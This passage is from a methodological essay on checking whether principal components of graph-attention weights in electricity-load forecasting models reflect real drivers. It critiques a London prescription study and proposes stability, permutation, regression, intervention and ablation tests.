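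$$\hat y_i = w \cdot h_i + b = \sum_k (w \cdot v_k)\, t_{ik} + b'$$

The prediction is therefore already a weighted sum of the component scores. Training adjusts the whole network until this sum matches the prescription rates, so a regression on all the components must fit the data it uses at least as well as the network does. Two components are nearly enough for this fit, which shows that the network represents its predictions compactly, but not that either component corresponds to anything in London. A network that had memorised random prescription rates could give the same result on its training data.

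Zhao and colleagues relate the components to real drivers by correlating them with the inputs. The first component has a correlation of −0.79 with air pollution and −0.54 with population density. Both change from the centre of London outwards, as do many other things, so, as with daylight and temperature, the correlations can't show which of them the component reflects. Zhao and colleagues also value the continuous gradients that their components form across the city. But Novembre and Stephens found that PCA tends to produce gradients from any data in which nearby places are similar.

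The paper also shows how easily components and variables can be mislabelled. In its results, the dense central boroughs have low scores on the first component, but its discussion links high scores to denser areas. The sign of a component is arbitrary, but changing it partway through a paper reverses every relationship a reader infers from it. The paper also appears to give one variable, with a correlation of 0.53, two nearly opposite names: housing deprivation in one passage and under-occupied housing in another. Zhao and colleagues do describe their method as correlational and say that the new associations need causal investigation.

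Attention weights do not feed directly into the final layer, so a fit between their principal components and the target is less automatic, but it is still weak evidence that a component corresponds to a real driver. The French models receive the past day's load as an input, and tomorrow's load resembles today's, so attention that only reflects the inputs will also predict the target.

### Checks before naming a component

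The checks below are listed in the order an analyst would sensibly run them, from those that need only the attention matrices to those that intervene in the model. Campagne and colleagues have published parts of two of these checks for graph attention.

| Check | Status for graph attention |
|---|---|
| Stability over seeds, heads and periods | Partly published: the evenness of attention over three training runs, but not the components |
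| Comparison with block-shuffled data | Proposal |
| Regression on candidate drivers, tested on held-out data | Proposal |
| The same PCA on the raw inputs | Proposal |
| Changing one driver and holding the rest fixed | Partly published: artificial data with a randomly switching coupling |
| Replacing attention by its mean plus a few components | Proposal |

**Stability.** A component that appears in only one training run describes that run. To compare components from two runs, the analyst multiplies their loadings edge by edge and adds up the products. The sum is near 1 or −1 if the components match. When two components have similar variances, comparing the planes they span is better, because the plane can be stable even if the components within it swap or rotate. If $V$ and $V'$ each hold two components as columns, the singular values of $V^\top V'$ are both 1 when the planes coincide.

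Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so they have to be matched before two runs can be compared. Correlating the runs' component scores doesn't require matching edges, because both runs process the same half-hours. On the British feeders, the evenness of the GATv2's attention was very similar across three runs, but the runs could still have given the most weight to different neighbours.

Shields and colleagues show one way to test whether components are stable over time. They computed components in sixteen overlapping 100-year windows of three climate simulations and correlated the patterns from every pair of windows. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in at least 88% of pairs in each simulation for the leading pattern, but in only 30% to 44% for the third.

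A null distribution shows how large a result could be by chance. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, shuffled its data 10,000 times to get a null distribution for the variance shares of its components. For attention weights, shuffling single samples is too lenient a test, because it destroys the persistence that produces misleading components. With 17,520 half-hourly samples shuffled individually, a typical chance correlation would be only 0.008, so almost any driver would look significant. Shuffling blocks of several days or weeks preserves the persistence within each block.

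The analyst chooses what to shuffle based on the claim being tested. To test whether attention weights change together across nodes, the analyst can shuffle the blocks separately for each receiving node, keeping all the edges into a node together so that their weights still sum to 1. To test whether a component is linked to temperature, the analyst can shuffle the temperature series and leave the component scores in order.

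To preserve a seasonal cycle, a permutation test has to shuffle whole years, so it can't be run on a single test year. Five years can be arranged in 120 orders, all of which keep winter aligned with winter. Shuffling years therefore tests whether the component follows temperature beyond the season they share, which is the more useful question.

The analyst should regress the component scores on all the candidate drivers together, and record how much worse the prediction becomes when each one is left out. The test data have to come from a separate period. Successive half-hours share almost all their past loads, so holding out random half-hours would put nearly identical inputs in the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues handled the spatial version of this problem well when they evaluated their model, by excluding all neighbourhoods within two steps of the test area from training. The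 equivalent for the French data is a gap of at least a day between the training and test periods, and preferably a test on a different year.

One check is to run the same PCA on the raw inputs. Attention weights are a function of the inputs, so they can make a pattern easier to see but cannot contain information that the inputs lack. If PCA on the inputs separates winter from summer just as well, the seasonal pattern in attention is probably carried over from the inputs.

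A success would look like the result on the artificial data with the hidden switch, where third-layer attention separated the two couplings. No principal component of the two inputs that signalled the couplings could have separated them.

For France, the available evidence suggests inheritance. The final vectors of the French networks with and without edges were about equally seasonal and very similar overall. Campagne and colleagues measured this similarity with linear CKA, which is 1 for two sets of vectors that differ only by rotation and scale. It was 0.945 for the French networks and 0.847 for the British feeders, so access to neighbours was associated with a larger change in the British case. Neither comparison involves attention weights, but both show how much of a network's internal structure can come from the inputs alone.

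**Changing one driver.** The analyst takes a set of real inputs, changes only the temperature, recomputes the attention matrices and measures how far the component scores move:

$$\Delta t_k = v_k \cdot \big(\alpha(\text{changed input}) - \alpha(\text{original input})\big)$$

Suppose the average scores for winter and summer differ by 0.42. If replacing the temperatures in winter inputs with summer temperatures moves the score by 0.05, and replacing the dates with summer dates moves it by 0.35, then the component mainly follows the date, which no correlation could have established. The two effects need not add up to 0.42, because other inputs also change with the season and the effects can interact.

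January dates with July temperatures do not occur in the training data, so the model's response to them may be erratic. Swapping the temperatures of two January days from different years is safer but produces smaller changes. Cold weather also raises demand, which then enters the model as past load. Changing temperature while holding past load fixed therefore measures only the direct effect of temperature. Measuring the full effect would require also changing past load, by an amount the analyst has to estimate.

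The random switching in Campagne and colleagues' artificial data serves much the same purpose, but the coupling never varied independently of the inputs that indicated it.

**Replacing attention by a few components.** A component can have a well-established driver and still be irrelevant to the forecasts. To find out, the analyst replaces the model's attention weights with

$$\tilde\alpha_s = \bar\alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_{sk}\, v_k$$

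and measures the forecast error without retraining. With $K = 0$, attention is frozen at its mean, so the increase in error shows what all the variation in attention is worth to this model. If the error rises by 10% at $K = 0$ and by only 1% at $K = 1$, the first component contains most of the variation that matters. The components should come from a different period than the one used to measure the error. Cross-validation of this kind is also a way to choose the number of components, which SOCR, a set of online statistics course notes, lists alongside comparison with random data.

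The replaced weights still sum to 1 at each node because the loadings sum to zero, but some can become negative. In the example with the curved response, keeping only the first component gives C a weight of −0.02 when $z = 2$, instead of 0.02. The analyst can set negative weights to zero and rescale the rest, or reconstruct the weights using log-ratios, which always gives positive weights.

Components with little variance are also worth testing, by adding each one separately to the mean. PCA ignores the messages, so the component with 60% of the variance may have little effect on the forecast.
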